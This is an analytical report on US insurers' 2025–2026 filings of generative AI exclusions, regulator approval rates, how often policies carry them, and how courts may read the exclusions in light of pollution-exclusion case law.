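AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were the first large insurers known to have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI, in late 2025. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers had also filed by April 2026, and regulators have refused very few requests. It is much less clear how often insurers attach the exclusions to policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own.

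### The insurers that filed

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Berkley had filed an AI exclusion. The exclusion would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products or services "incorporating" it, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" in its filing and wrote that the exposure to claims would "likely increase over time". CSIS interprets AIG's statement about its plans to mean that the company has secured the option to exclude AI but has not yet exercised that option. AIG could start adding the exclusion to policies at renewal without filing again.

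In 2026, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers sought approval to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which drew on reporting by the technology publication The Information. CSIS also names Tokio Marine and Fairfax Financial, and reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. It doesn't explain whether it counted companies in the same insurance group separately.

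| Insurer | Filing known by | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | Late 2025 | Has said it has no current plans to use the exclusion |
| Great American | Late 2025 | Among the top filers of policy forms in early 2026 |
| W. R. Berkley | Late 2025 | Wrote its own "absolute" exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies |
| Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers | April 2026 | Sought exclusions for general liability policies |
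| Liberty Mutual, AXA | April 2026 | Together made almost 28% of the generative AI exclusion filings that Insuraviews analyzed |
| Tokio Marine, Fairfax Financial | September 2026 | Named by CSIS as active filers |

Public reports rarely make clear whether an insurer adopted ISO's forms or wrote its own. Rosanes wrote in September that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed "the ISO forms or proprietary equivalents" by April, without saying which insurer did which. Of the five, only Berkley has a published wording that is clearly its own. The difference matters to customers because the wordings vary widely in the coverage they remove.

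Adopting ISO's forms is also weaker evidence that an insurer wants to exclude AI than writing its own exclusion would be. ISO included its generative AI exclusions in a multistate revision of its general liability forms. According to PropertyCasualty360, the same revision added endorsements on assault or battery, human trafficking and punitive damages, and updated the war exclusion. An insurer of hotels might adopt the whole package to get the human trafficking exclusion and never use the AI exclusions that came with it.

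### What Insuraviews found in the filings

The most detailed public analysis of who filed, and for which policies, comes from Insuraviews, which turns insurers' state filings into searchable data, mainly for insurers. It analyzed more than 40,000 forms on all subjects that insurers filed from January 1 to April 21, 2026, and presented the results in a webinar that Big “I” summarized. About 38% of the forms, or roughly 15,000, were exclusions, about twice the number that extended coverage.

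About 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies. The presenters concluded that insurers were "protecting their top-layer exposures first" and expected the exclusions to spread to the primary policies underneath. If they are right, some businesses already have an umbrella policy that excludes AI-related injuries their CGL policy would cover.

But insurers seem to file exclusions of every kind in this pattern. Insuraviews also counted exclusions by line of business, and umbrella and excess policies account for 40% of that table too:

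| Line of business | Exclusions of every kind | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial umbrella and excess | 5,498 | 40% |
| CGL | 2,389 | 17% |
| Other liability | 2,156 | 16% |
| Commercial package and businessowners | 1,487 | 11% |
| Commercial auto | 748 | 5% |
| Commercial property | 412 | 3% |
| D&O | 358 | 3% |
| Professional liability | 342 | 2% |
| Employment practices | 290 | 2% |
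| Homeowners | 178 | 1% |
| Total | 13,858 | 100% |

More than half of the human trafficking exclusions and most of the war exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, so the 40% figure for AI doesn't show that insurers are treating AI differently from other risks.

The table's 2,389 CGL exclusions are a separate count from the 2,369 generative AI records that Trades Coverage found in force, and the similarity is a coincidence. The 2,389 include exclusions for war, cyber incidents, assault and anything else that insurers wanted to remove from CGL policies, whether or not the forms had taken effect. Other rows also appear to include many exclusions unrelated to AI. For example, insurers filed 146 exclusions in professional and E&O lines for PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products. If all 146 belong in the professional liability row, they make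 up 43% of it. Big “I” gives no total for generative AI exclusions, so the percentages for AI can't be turned into numbers of forms.

Seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI exclusion filings, and two of them, Liberty Mutual and AXA, made almost 28%. The presenters thought this concentration suggested "coordinated form development and ISO influence rather than independent market innovation".

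ISO's influence can explain the pattern even if the seven had no agreement, because each large group that adopts ISO's forms for all its companies and states produces many similar filings. The presenters found that the filings' definitions of generative AI generally matched ISO's.

Most of the filings come from seven companies and will have little effect on customers if those companies leave their exclusions unused. If the companies instead attach them at every renewal, the exclusions could quickly reach a large part of the market.

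### How often regulators approved the exclusions

Two sources gave very different approval rates in the spring of 2026. According to PYMNTS, The Information's April 23 article, *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*, reported that regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Insuraviews' presenters put the rate at just over 41%.

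| | The Information | Insuraviews |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published April 23, 2026 | Forms filed January 1 to April 21, 2026 |
| Whose requests | Subsidiaries of large insurers | Insurers generally |
| Approved | More than 80% | More than 41% |
| Disapproved | No figure in the accounts by PYMNTS and CSIS | Less than 1% |

Regulators approved 41% of the filings and disapproved fewer than 1 in 100. About 58% were neither approved nor disapproved.

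The obvious explanation is that these filings were still pending. If all of them were, regulators had approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. That is consistent with The Information's "more than 80%", but a reporter who had found 98% would probably have given a higher figure. More likely, The Information's total also included some undecided or withdrawn requests.

Pending filings are probably a large part of the 58%, but not all of it, based on a rough estimate from the length of review periods. Insuraviews' data covers 111 days. If insurers filed at a steady rate and every regulator took 30 days, as New York may, about 27% of the filings would still have been pending at the end. With North Carolina's 90 days, the share would be 81%. For 58% to be pending, the average wait would have to be about 64 days. Some regulators may take that long, especially if they send questions back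 to the insurer. But insurers filed almost a third of Insuraviews' 40,000 forms in January, and filings of AI exclusions peaked in February in the Trades Coverage data, so fewer should have been pending by late April than if insurers had filed at a steady rate.

Another part of the filings without a decision may be forms that never needed approval. About thirty states require prior approval for commercial forms. Elsewhere, a regulator may only record that it has received the form, so the filing may never get a decision. Suppose insurers had filed equally in all states, and only the prior-approval states had issued approvals. Then about 40% of the filings would have needed no approval, 41% would have been approved, and only about 18% would have been waiting for a decision. The real split must differ, because Maryland was one of the three states with the most approvals, yet it lets insurers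 use commercial forms after filing them and waiting 30 working days. Either Maryland's regulator marks such forms as approved, or The Information used the word "approved" broadly.

The two figures also describe different insurers. The Information looked at subsidiaries of large insurers, some of which filed in 2025, so regulators had had more time to decide on their filings. Insuraviews counted only forms filed from January 1. CSIS mentions in the body of its paper that the 80% figure is restricted to large insurers, but its executive summary and key judgments apply it to "carrier requests" in general. Insuraviews' data as of April doesn't support that broader claim.

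Insuraviews and The Information differ less on how often regulators refused requests than their headline numbers suggest. Insuraviews found at least 41 approvals for every disapproval. The Information's figure allows for a higher refusal rate, but at most one request in five.

### Why regulators refused some exclusions

Insuraviews' presenters said regulators rejected some exclusions because they were too broad, didn't define generative AI or defined it inadequately, according to Big “I”. Regulators rejected others for stating that the insurer had no duty to defend the customer, which they often see as an "overreach".

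The last reason was conflict with new state AI laws. Big “I” doesn't describe a particular conflict, but one might arise if a state made businesses liable for harm from the AI they use. An exclusion could then leave an injured person with a valid claim against a business that can't pay it.

ISO's forms avoid some of these objections. They define generative AI, and the main exclusion has no separate sentence about the duty to defend. A state that has already accepted ISO's filing also has little reason to refuse the same wording from an insurer. Most of the filings used ISO's language or something close to it, so a low rate of disapproval is not surprising. The objections probably apply mostly to wordings that insurers wrote themselves.

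A low disapproval rate can also understate how often regulators resist. When a regulator objects to a draft, the insurer may narrow the wording or withdraw it, and neither counts as a disapproval.

One presenter said that new kinds of exclusion usually meet "a much higher disapproval rate". In her view, regulators were treating the generative AI exclusions as a standard tool for managing risk rather than as a restriction of coverage. The approval figures alone don't show what regulators thought, because in many states a form counts as approved if the regulator doesn't act by the deadline. The presenters did not rule out regulators demanding more specific language later.

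No state appears to have banned generative AI exclusions or withdrawn its approvals by early December 2026. Insurance regulators' work on AI has mainly concerned how insurers use it themselves. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 that sets expectations for governance, testing and bias monitoring, but it covers only AI in insurers' own operations. CSIS has proposed that the NAIC convene a working group of federal and state officials on the exclusions before insurers start writing a second generation of forms.

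Connecticut's latest proposal also concerns insurers' own AI. It would require ongoing testing of the systems they use in underwriting and claims, and a way to halt unauthorized AI actions, according to *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026). Connecticut was one of the three states that approved the most AI exclusions, and the proposal would not help a business that loses coverage for its own AI.

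### How many policies carry an exclusion

No one has published a count or reliable estimate of how many policies have a generative AI exclusion. The most direct evidence of their use is the wording that lawyers and brokers have seen. The exclusion for generative AI use "by the insured" in Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook* came from an actual policy, so at least one insurer has attached one. Bolivar's *Amwins outlines impact of AI on 2026 market conditions* reports that Amwins, a wholesale broker that helps retail brokers find coverage for difficult risks, said before the ISO forms took effect that many insurers had begun to introduce AI exclusions.

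Verisk wrote the standard forms and talks to the insurers that use them, but Joe Lam, its vice president of liability, did not know in July 2026 how many insurers were adopting the exclusions, according to Carrier Management. He reported "a high degree of interest", and added that any new endorsement from Verisk attracts interest. Alana McMullin, the insurance lawyer, said in the same article that insurers were still weighing their options. She expected rapid adoption of some kind of AI exclusion in most lines of coverage, but saw reasons for insurers to hesitate. Almost every business now uses AI, so an insurer with a broad exclusion may lose customers to one without it. Some insurers may prefer to keep the risk and charge more for it.

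In October, at least six months after Chubb had filed, its chief executive, Evan Greenberg, still spoke of exclusions as something to come. On a quarterly results call, he said he could imagine a combination of "coverage clarifications, ultimately – exclusions and separate AI-related liability coverages" (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). He was talking about the whole industry, and Chubb may already have attached exclusions to some policies. But his remarks suggest that most liability policies did not yet have one.

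#### Evidence that most policies have not changed

In February, the broker Gallagher reported that most policy wordings did not specifically address AI, although several lines of insurance were already seeing AI-related claims (Souter, 2026, *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*). Insurers had only been able to use the ISO forms for a few weeks by then, so the survey is weak evidence about the rest of the year.

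Later in the spring, Greg Eskins of the broker Marsh said the market had been restrained about adding either exclusions or express coverage for AI. Kara Higginbotham of the insurer Zurich North America thought it was usually unnecessary to amend policies for AI, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*. Because Eskins works on cyber insurance and Higginbotham on cyber and professional liability, their comments are better evidence about those policies than about CGL policies, for which ISO had just supplied a ready-made exclusion. Marsh's chief executive has since criticized broad AI exclusions as a source of "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

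On September 18, Insurance Business published *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026), an article about a think tank's report. Later that day, it changed the headline to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Two days earlier, Rosanes's article about the ISO forms had carried the headline that the exclusion was "already on thousands of CGL policies".

The two headlines could both be true. The September 18 article concerns cyber and E&O insurance as well as other liability risks, so it may describe different policies. "Most carriers" is also a count of insurers, and a few insurers can have many customers. In a market with 100 insurers and a million policies, if only the three largest insurers excluded AI and each had 100,000 policies, 97% of insurers would be silent on AI, but 30% of policies would exclude it. Seven insurers made most of the AI exclusion filings,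 so the number of silent insurers is a poor guide to the number of affected customers.

In September, CSIS, which strongly criticizes the exclusions, also wrote about their widespread use as still to come. It said that people in the market generally agreed that existing policies covered AI, and that the next round of renewals "could be the first" in which exclusions were the norm. In November, Allianz Commercial warned of hidden AI-related losses in cyber, D&O and liability policies (Rosanes, 2026, *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*). This suggests that many policies still cover such losses, though some of the claims may fall under policies issued before the exclusions existed.

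#### The warnings of late 2026

Brokers and others were more alarmed in the autumn. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported in October that brokers were urging businesses to check whether their insurance still covered AI risks. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) said that exclusions were spreading through CGL and E&O policies and that most clients had not checked. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, in an Australian trade publication, had earlier reported that commercial insurers had gone from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions after ISO released its forms.

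Erin Kenneally, an AI insurance specialist, said on a podcast in November that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it, and that many companies had lost coverage without knowing it (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Her new company, DLTASKOP, aims to give underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it stands to gain if insurers and their customers want an alternative to exclusions.

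The advice to check a policy is sound even if exclusions are rare, because checking takes little effort and an uninsured injury claim can ruin a small firm. The warnings are weaker evidence of how many policies have changed, because "spreading" is accurate whether exclusions have gone from 1% to 2% of policies or from 10% to 50%. Brokers also hear most about policies with a problem, since clients whose AI coverage didn't change at renewal have no reason to mention it.

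#### Figures that do not measure use

PYMNTS cites a law firm's figure that ISO forms underlie roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies. That figure doesn't measure how common AI exclusions are, because the exclusions are optional and the property and casualty market also includes home and car insurance.

CSIS reproduces a table that compares 14 types of AI risk with eight types of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, published the table in October 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect. Many of these exclusions reflect the ordinary limits of each policy. For example, a CGL policy generally doesn't cover patent infringement, with or without AI. The table shows coverage for bodily injury and property damage from AI defects as available under CGL and product liability policies, but CG 40 47 would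 now remove coverage for those losses.

*Gallagher Re*, an article on the trade site Captive.com, summarized a survey by the reinsurance broker of the same name. One in five insurance professionals surveyed said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the previous year, and insurance fully covered just over half of these losses. AI exclusions might explain why some of the others weren't fully covered, but so might deductibles, policy limits or the lack of a suitable policy. When asked how insurers would respond to AI, respondents mentioned exclusions less often than new AI policies, special endorsements, clearer wording and updated renewal questionnaires.

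#### What renewals could show by now

In July, McMullin expected policy renewals to show more clearly how widely the exclusions were being used. If annual policies renew evenly through the year, more than 90% came up for renewal between January 1 and December 5, 2026. But insurers could not have added an exclusion to all of them, because the forms took effect at different times. In a state where an insurer's exclusion took effect on July 1, about 43% of that insurer's policies there would have come up for renewal by December 5.

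Some insurers appear to have begun attaching AI exclusions, but most business liability policies probably still have none. That estimate is uncertain, especially for surplus lines, where insurers can use a new exclusion without filing it. As late as the December 7 issue of Insurance Journal, Lyons wrote that insurers "are starting to" address AI expressly in their policies.

Many commercial policies renew on January 1. Most of the exclusions were not ready for the January 1, 2026 renewals because insurers were still filing them and regulators had not yet decided on them. On January 1, 2027, insurers with forms in force will be able to attach them to these policies for the first time.

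## How much AI involvement is enough to lose coverage?

CG 40 47, ISO's broadest exclusion, lets an insurer refuse a claim if the injury or damage arose out of generative AI. Using AI somewhere on a job is very unlikely to be enough to lose coverage. An AI error that contributed to the injury may well be enough, even if a person also made a mistake, though that depends partly on the state. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a generative AI exclusion, so lawyers have to predict how courts will rule from cases about other exclusions, especially those for pollution.

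### The single-estimate claim

In August, Rosanes wrote that if a contractor used AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job, the exclusion could apply to a later claim on that project. He added that the connection to AI mattered, not how much of the work used it. He also quoted a narrower claim from Matt Levin, head of research at Trades Coverage, who said the exclusion could apply "if that work contributes to a later claim".

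Levin was talking about AI output that helps cause a loss. Without that condition, a contractor might think that one AI-assisted estimate puts coverage at risk for every later claim on the job, including one from a pedestrian hit by a falling hammer.

ISO's wording supports Levin, because it excludes only injury or damage that itself arises out of generative AI. Rosanes is right that the proportion of AI involvement doesn't matter, though, because a single AI error, such as one undersized beam, can bring down a floor.

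An estimate is also an unlikely way to hurt someone. If AI makes the estimate too low, the contractor usually just loses money on the job, which a CGL policy wouldn't cover anyway. An estimate becomes dangerous when the crew builds from it, for instance by installing only as many anchors as it lists. Cohen Seglias gives examples with a more direct link to physical harm, such as a flawed structural calculation or an invented building specification. In September, Rosanes described another from the Reed Smith white paper, in which a company uses AI to investigate accidents or choose corrective measures, and the AI's output contributes to a worker's injury. (CGL policies generally exclude injuries to the customer's own employees, so the worker would probably have to be someone else's.)

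Some lawyers describe the exclusion in terms closer to Rosanes's. Gonzales and McMullin (2026), in *The AI Coverage Gap*, warn that even incidental use of AI "may be sufficient" to trigger it, and The Legal Intelligencer says it could apply to claims with only a "tangential relationship" to generative AI. But Gonzales and McMullin think strong arguments for coverage remain when AI is associated with a claim. Jones Day expects insurers to deny claims that involve only incidental AI use, and tells policyholders to resist. Before renewal, lawyers who advise policyholders have good reason to stress how broad an exclusion is, and after a loss they have good reason to stress how narrow it is. Their warnings are therefore more useful for anticipating what insurers may argue than for predicting what courts will decide.

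### How courts read "arising out of"

*The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, says the phrase "arising out of" is often broader than businesspeople expect. AI doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm, and the firm expects disputes over whether the connection between the two was close enough. Many courts require only some causal connection, but states differ on how the phrase applies in an exclusion.

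Florida courts read "arising out of" broadly. In *Taurus Holdings v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty* (2005), cities had sued a gun maker over the costs of gun violence, and its liability policies excluded injuries arising out of its products. The Florida Supreme Court held that the phrase is broader than "caused by". It requires more than a coincidental connection between the product and the injury, but the product need not be the proximate cause, meaning the cause the law holds responsible. The exclusion therefore applied even though other people had fired the guns.

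South Carolina reads the same phrase narrowly. In *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual* (1993), its supreme court held that "arising out of" in a general liability policy exclusion means "caused by". An insurer there would need to show a more direct link between the AI and the injury.

Even Florida's reading doesn't make every AI-assisted job uninsured. A contractor might win a job with a proposal written by AI, and a plank might later fall on a passer-by. Without the proposal, the contractor would not have been on the site and the plank would not have fallen. But the AI had nothing to do with how the plank fell, and its role looks like the kind of coincidence that the Florida court ruled out as a sufficient connection.

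The single-estimate warning better fits exclusions that some insurers have written themselves, such as the one Haynes Boone found for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI.

### What the insurer has to prove

A customer must first show that a claim falls within the policy's basic coverage. The insurer must then prove that an exclusion applies, a rule the California Supreme Court restated in *MacKinnon v. Truck Ins. Exch.* (2003). To rely on CG 40 47, an insurer would have to show that the tool meets the definition of generative AI, that the tool produced the output in question, and that the injury arose out of it.

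It may be hard to prove what the tool produced. An employee might have used a personal chatbot account, or nobody might have kept the conversation. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so the insurer can't reliably recreate the original answer. If the evidence is missing, the insurer should lose, because it has the burden of proof. But CGL policies require customers to cooperate with the insurer's investigation, so a contractor that deletes its chat history after an accident may put its coverage at greater risk than the exclusion does.

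The burden of proof can change if the exclusion has an exception. In *Aydin Corp. v. First State Ins. Co.* (1998), the California Supreme Court held that the policyholder had to prove that pollution was "sudden and accidental" to restore coverage under an exception to an older pollution exclusion. A California business that negotiated an exception for incidental AI use would therefore probably have to prove that its use was incidental. It might do better to narrow the exclusion itself, for example to harm "caused by" generative AI, because the insurer would then have to prove that closer link.

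### Unclear wording

If an exclusion has two reasonable meanings, courts generally choose the one that favors the policyholder, even if the other is the better reading, because the insurer supplied the wording. Law360's *Mealey's Emerging Insurance Disputes* reported that in July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside a ruling that an intellectual property exclusion unambiguously barred coverage, because the policyholder had offered a reasonable alternative reading.

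In *MacKinnon*, the California court required an exclusion to be "conspicuous, plain and clear" and asked how a layperson might reasonably understand it. But disagreement over a clause's meaning doesn't by itself make the clause ambiguous. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took this view in *Peace* (1999), a lead paint case that the California court discusses, although courts elsewhere had interpreted similar wording differently.

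ISO's AI exclusion applies to injury arising out of generative AI, which it defines as a "system or model". It never mentions using that system or relying on its output. A contractor could therefore argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to a collapse caused by an engineer's decision to follow the AI, because only something like a robot steered by AI can injure a person by itself. This argument would probably fail because ISO's examples of AI output include text and code, and text usually hurts people only when someone acts on it.

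Policyholders may also use the new exclusions to interpret old policies. Policyholder Pulse argues that if insurers needed an AI exclusion in 2026, their earlier policies probably covered AI-related claims. An insurer would reply that it was only making its intention clear. The argument usually helps only if the injury happened while an older policy was in force.

### The pollution exclusion as a precedent

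The closest precedent is the pollution exclusion. Insurers added it to the standard CGL policy in 1970, with an exception for "sudden and accidental" releases. After years of litigation over those words, they removed the exception in 1985, creating what became known as the "absolute" pollution exclusion. It defines a pollutant as any "irritant or contaminant", which, read literally, includes many ordinary substances. Courts then had to decide whether an exclusion written for environmental disasters also removed coverage for everyday accidents.

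In *MacKinnon*, a landlord hired a pest control company to kill yellow jackets at an apartment building. A tenant died, and her parents sued, alleging that pesticide had killed her and that nobody had warned or evacuated her. The landlord's insurer argued that the pollution exclusion applied because pesticides can irritate and spraying disperses them. The California Supreme Court ruled against the insurer. It reasoned that almost any substance can be an irritant, so the insurer's reading would exclude claims over an allergic reaction to pool chlorine or the misuse of iodine on a cut. The court limited the exclusion to events "commonly thought of as pollution".

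Florida's highest court had taken the opposite approach to a quite similar accident in *Deni Associates* (1998), and reached the opposite result. As the California Supreme Court describes that case, the Florida court applied the exclusion to injuries from insecticide accidentally sprayed on bystanders. It refused to consider why insurers had written the exclusion, because it found the words clear.

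Insurers had been using the 1985 wording for 18 years when the California court ruled. The court listed ten state supreme court decisions that favored a narrow reading and five that favored a broad one. Pennsylvania was on both lists because its supreme court had found that the exclusion did not apply to a child's lead paint poisoning, but did apply to a worker who fell after breathing fumes from a concrete compound.

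A pollution exclusion can still bar coverage when a court reads it narrowly. In *American Cas. Co. of Reading, Pa. v. Miller* (2008), a furniture-stripping business released a chemical solvent into a public sewer and seriously injured a worker there. The California Court of Appeal followed *MacKinnon* and ruled for the insurer because ordinary people would regard the release as pollution.

A court that took the same approach to CG 40 47 might limit it to harm that people commonly associate with AI, such as a dangerous instruction from a chatbot. For example, a foreman might ask a chatbot to translate the next day's start time for a worker, who arrives on time and drops a brick on someone. Hardly anyone would call this an AI accident, and the narrower reading could avoid the absurd result of excluding it from coverage.

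However, insurers have a better case than they did with pollution. The California Supreme Court relied on evidence that insurers had aimed the pollution exclusion at environmental cleanup and long-term contamination, whereas ISO wrote its AI exclusions for AI. An unsafe calculation by a chatbot is close to the core of what those exclusions were meant to exclude. The court also noted a lack of evidence that insurers had told customers or regulators about such a large loss of coverage, or had lowered premiums in return. An insurer would be in a stronger position if it had sent customers a clear notice of the AI exclusion or lowered their premiums.

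### When AI is only one of the causes

Most construction accidents have several causes, and AI will rarely act without people. A chatbot may give a bad answer, an engineer may fail to check it, and a crew may miss the warning signs.

The Washington Supreme Court case *Xia v. ProBuilders Specialty Insurance Company RRG* (2017) arose from a contractor's mistake. Zhaoyun Xia bought a new home in 2006 and soon felt ill. A technician found an incorrectly installed exhaust vent on the water heater and carbon monoxide flowing into the basement. The builder's CGL policy had a broad pollution exclusion, and its insurer, ProBuilders, refused to defend or pay. Xia settled with the builder for $2 million and agreed not to collect it from the builder in exchange for its rights against ProBuilders.

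The court agreed with ProBuilders that carbon monoxide was a pollutant and that the exclusion was clear, but ProBuilders still lost because Washington applies a rule called "efficient proximate cause". Under this rule, if a covered event sets off a chain of events that leads to a loss, the policy covers the loss even if it excludes a later event in the chain. Here, the covered event was the careless installation, and the release of gas came afterwards.

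ProBuilders had tried to avoid this result by writing its exclusion to apply regardless of what caused the pollution or whether another cause had acted "in any sequence" with it. The Washington Supreme Court refused to let that wording defeat the rule. ISO's AI exclusion has no such wording and uses only the phrase "arising out of".

How much *Xia* helps contractors depends on the order of events. The court said insurers may exclude losses when the excluded event starts the chain of events and is the sole or predominant cause. It distinguished an earlier case, *Quadrant*, in which fumes from a deck sealant made a tenant ill. The sealant was toxic even when used as intended, and no covered event came before the release of its fumes, so the exclusion applied.

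A dispute over AI could depend on which of these cases it resembles more. The contractor would compare the chatbot to the water heater, a useful tool that became dangerous through someone's carelessness, and argue that the first event was a person's decision to rely on AI without a proper check. The insurer would compare the chatbot's wrong answer to the sealant, and argue that the wrong answer was the first harmful event and the human errors came later. The insurer's comparison seems better when AI produces the design, and the contractor's is better when AI gives a sound answer to a badly worded question.

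The Washington Supreme Court also said that an insurer could use clear language to exclude a particular kind of negligence, such as the faulty installation of water heaters. An insurer might argue that CG 40 47 does this for AI, but ProBuilders lost even though its policy named pollution as an excluded risk.

Six of the nine justices found coverage, and the court later declined to reconsider, according to *Wash. Justices Won't Rethink Pollution Exclusion Ruling* (2017). Justice Barbara Madsen objected in her dissent that the court had previously applied the rule only to "first-party" coverage, such as a homeowner's claim for damage to the home, and not to liability insurance. Other states do not have to follow Washington, and a court that enforces broad exclusions as written might reach Madsen's result.

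### When the complaint never mentions AI

A person injured by a collapsing deck may not know that the builder used AI to choose the joists, so the complaint will probably allege negligence without mentioning AI. To decide whether an insurer must defend the builder, many courts compare the complaint with the policy. This is known as the "eight corners" rule, after the four corners of each document. If neither the complaint nor anything else the court considers in that comparison points to AI, the insurer has to provide a defense.

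The insurer may then learn about the AI when the builder hands over emails or an engineer testifies. It can reserve its rights while it investigates and later ask a court to rule that it owes nothing. Some states let an insurer consider facts outside the complaint.

*MacKinnon* shows how a defense can end partway through a case. The landlord's insurer hired a lawyer for him in November 1997 and reserved its rights in December. The following June, it decided that the pollution exclusion applied and set its withdrawal for July 20, 1998. The landlord hired his own lawyer and settled with the tenant's parents for $10,000. The ruling that the insurer had misread the exclusion did not come until 2003.

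Injured people usually want the defendant to have insurance, so their lawyers have a reason to describe the case as ordinary negligence. This mainly helps get the insurer to cover the defendant's legal defense, because whether it must pay damages depends on what actually happened. If the parties settle before trial, no judge or jury has decided whether AI contributed, and the insurer and its customer may have to resolve that question separately.

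Some complaints will mention AI alongside other failings, such as poor supervision or a missing guardrail. Policyholder Pulse says the insurer must generally defend the whole suit if any claim in it is potentially covered, so CG 40 47 is a weak basis for refusing a defense unless AI is the only cause alleged in the complaint.

A wrong refusal to defend can be expensive. The Washington Supreme Court held that ProBuilders acted in bad faith because it overlooked a possible covered cause, even though it read its exclusion's wording correctly. A seventh justice agreed that ProBuilders should have defended the builder, but concluded that it did not have to pay for Xia's injuries. Madsen thought it unfair to find an insurer in bad faith for failing to anticipate a new application of the rule. A Washington insurer that is unsure about an AI exclusion would be wise to defend first and argue about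 coverage later.

### Could an exclusion make the coverage illusory?

Courts sometimes refuse to read an exclusion so broadly that it makes coverage "illusory", meaning that it takes away what the customer paid for. Policyholder Pulse argues that AI exclusions could have this effect, because businesses increasingly use AI in marketing, customer service, logistics and other routine work. If any link to AI were enough to exclude a claim, an insurer could eventually find one in almost every claim.

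The argument is weak for most contractors today. A roofer whose policy has CG 40 47 is still covered if a ladder falls on a car or a customer trips over a hose. The argument is stronger for a company that sells a chatbot, since nearly every claim about its product might arise out of generative AI. It could also help an advertising agency that uses AI for almost all its work and has lost Coverage B through CG 40 48, although the insurer would point out that the agency still has all of Coverage A.

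Even a court that accepted the argument might not cancel the exclusion. In *MacKinnon*, the court objected that the insurer's interpretation would cut a "broad and arbitrary swath" through CGL coverage, but it narrowed the pollution exclusion rather than cancelling it. A judge could likewise narrow an AI exclusion by requiring a real causal link between the AI use and the loss. That would protect a contractor whose AI use was incidental, but not one whose AI-designed beam had failed.

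The argument may become stronger as AI spreads. If AI eventually helps with nearly every drawing, schedule and safety plan, a causal link will be much easier to find, and the same exclusion wording will remove far more coverage.

### Why there is no ruling yet

ISO's main form has been available only since January 2026, and a court can't interpret it until an insurer and a customer disagree over a claim. In the pollution cases, *MacKinnon* came seven years after the tenant's death, and *Xia* more than ten years after the technician found the faulty vent. Trial courts could rule on AI exclusions much sooner, particularly on the duty to defend, which is often disputed early. Some disputes will end in private settlements or arbitration, without a public ruling.

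In the December 7 issue of Insurance Journal, Lyons still described disputes over the new exclusions as a future possibility. He called the exclusions a rational response to real uncertainty.

Bloomberg Government's *Meta Loses Bid for Insurance in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2026) reported that a Delaware judge had freed Meta's liability insurers from paying to defend suits over harm to children. The judge found that the suits alleged only intentional conduct, so there was no "occurrence", which in a liability policy essentially means an accident. So the insurers did not need an AI exclusion to win. Barnes & Thornburg's *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* criticizes the decision, questioning why the court should treat the intentional design of software differently from that of any other product.

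Insurers might try the same argument against a contractor that deliberately chose to use AI. It should usually fail, because choosing to use AI doesn't mean intending it to give a dangerous answer.

### Three uses of AI on a building job

The table applies the three states' rules to a contractor whose CGL policy includes CG 40 47. In the second case, the AI undercounts the anchors for a wall panel, the crew installs too few, and the panel falls on someone. In the third, the beam is too small and the floor collapses. The results are predictions because no court has decided such a case.

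| What AI did | Florida: some causal connection | South Carolina: "caused by" | Washington: predominant cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cover letter for the bid | Exclusion should not apply | Exclusion should not apply | Exclusion should not apply |
| Measured quantities and got them wrong | Probably applies, if the tool is generative AI | Arguable | Depends on whether the count or the crew's work was the predominant cause |
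| Proposed a beam size that an engineer approved | Very likely applies | Probably applies | Probably applies, unless the engineer's error was the predominant cause |

The cover letter helped the contractor win the job but did not affect how anyone did the work, so an injury on the site doesn't arise out of the letter in any ordinary sense. The result could change if the letter caused the harm, for example by defaming a rival bidder.

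If the tool got the quantities wrong, much depends on what happened next. If the crew noticed the shortage and ordered more anchors, the mistake delayed the work but had nothing to do with a later injury. If the crew relied on the count, the AI contributed to the injury. The contractor could still argue that the drawings showed the correct number and that the real cause was that the crew didn't follow them. The insurer also has to prove that the measuring tool was generative AI, which could be difficult if it only recognized and counted symbols.

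The beam is the contractor's hardest case. If the engineer accepted the proposed size, the approval doesn't break the link to AI, because the beam was built with the AI's mistake. The contractor has a better argument if the engineer ignored the proposal and made the same mistake in a separate calculation, because the floor would have collapsed even without the AI. Most real cases will probably fall between these two, with an engineer who did a quick check and was more willing to accept the answer because it was already on the screen.

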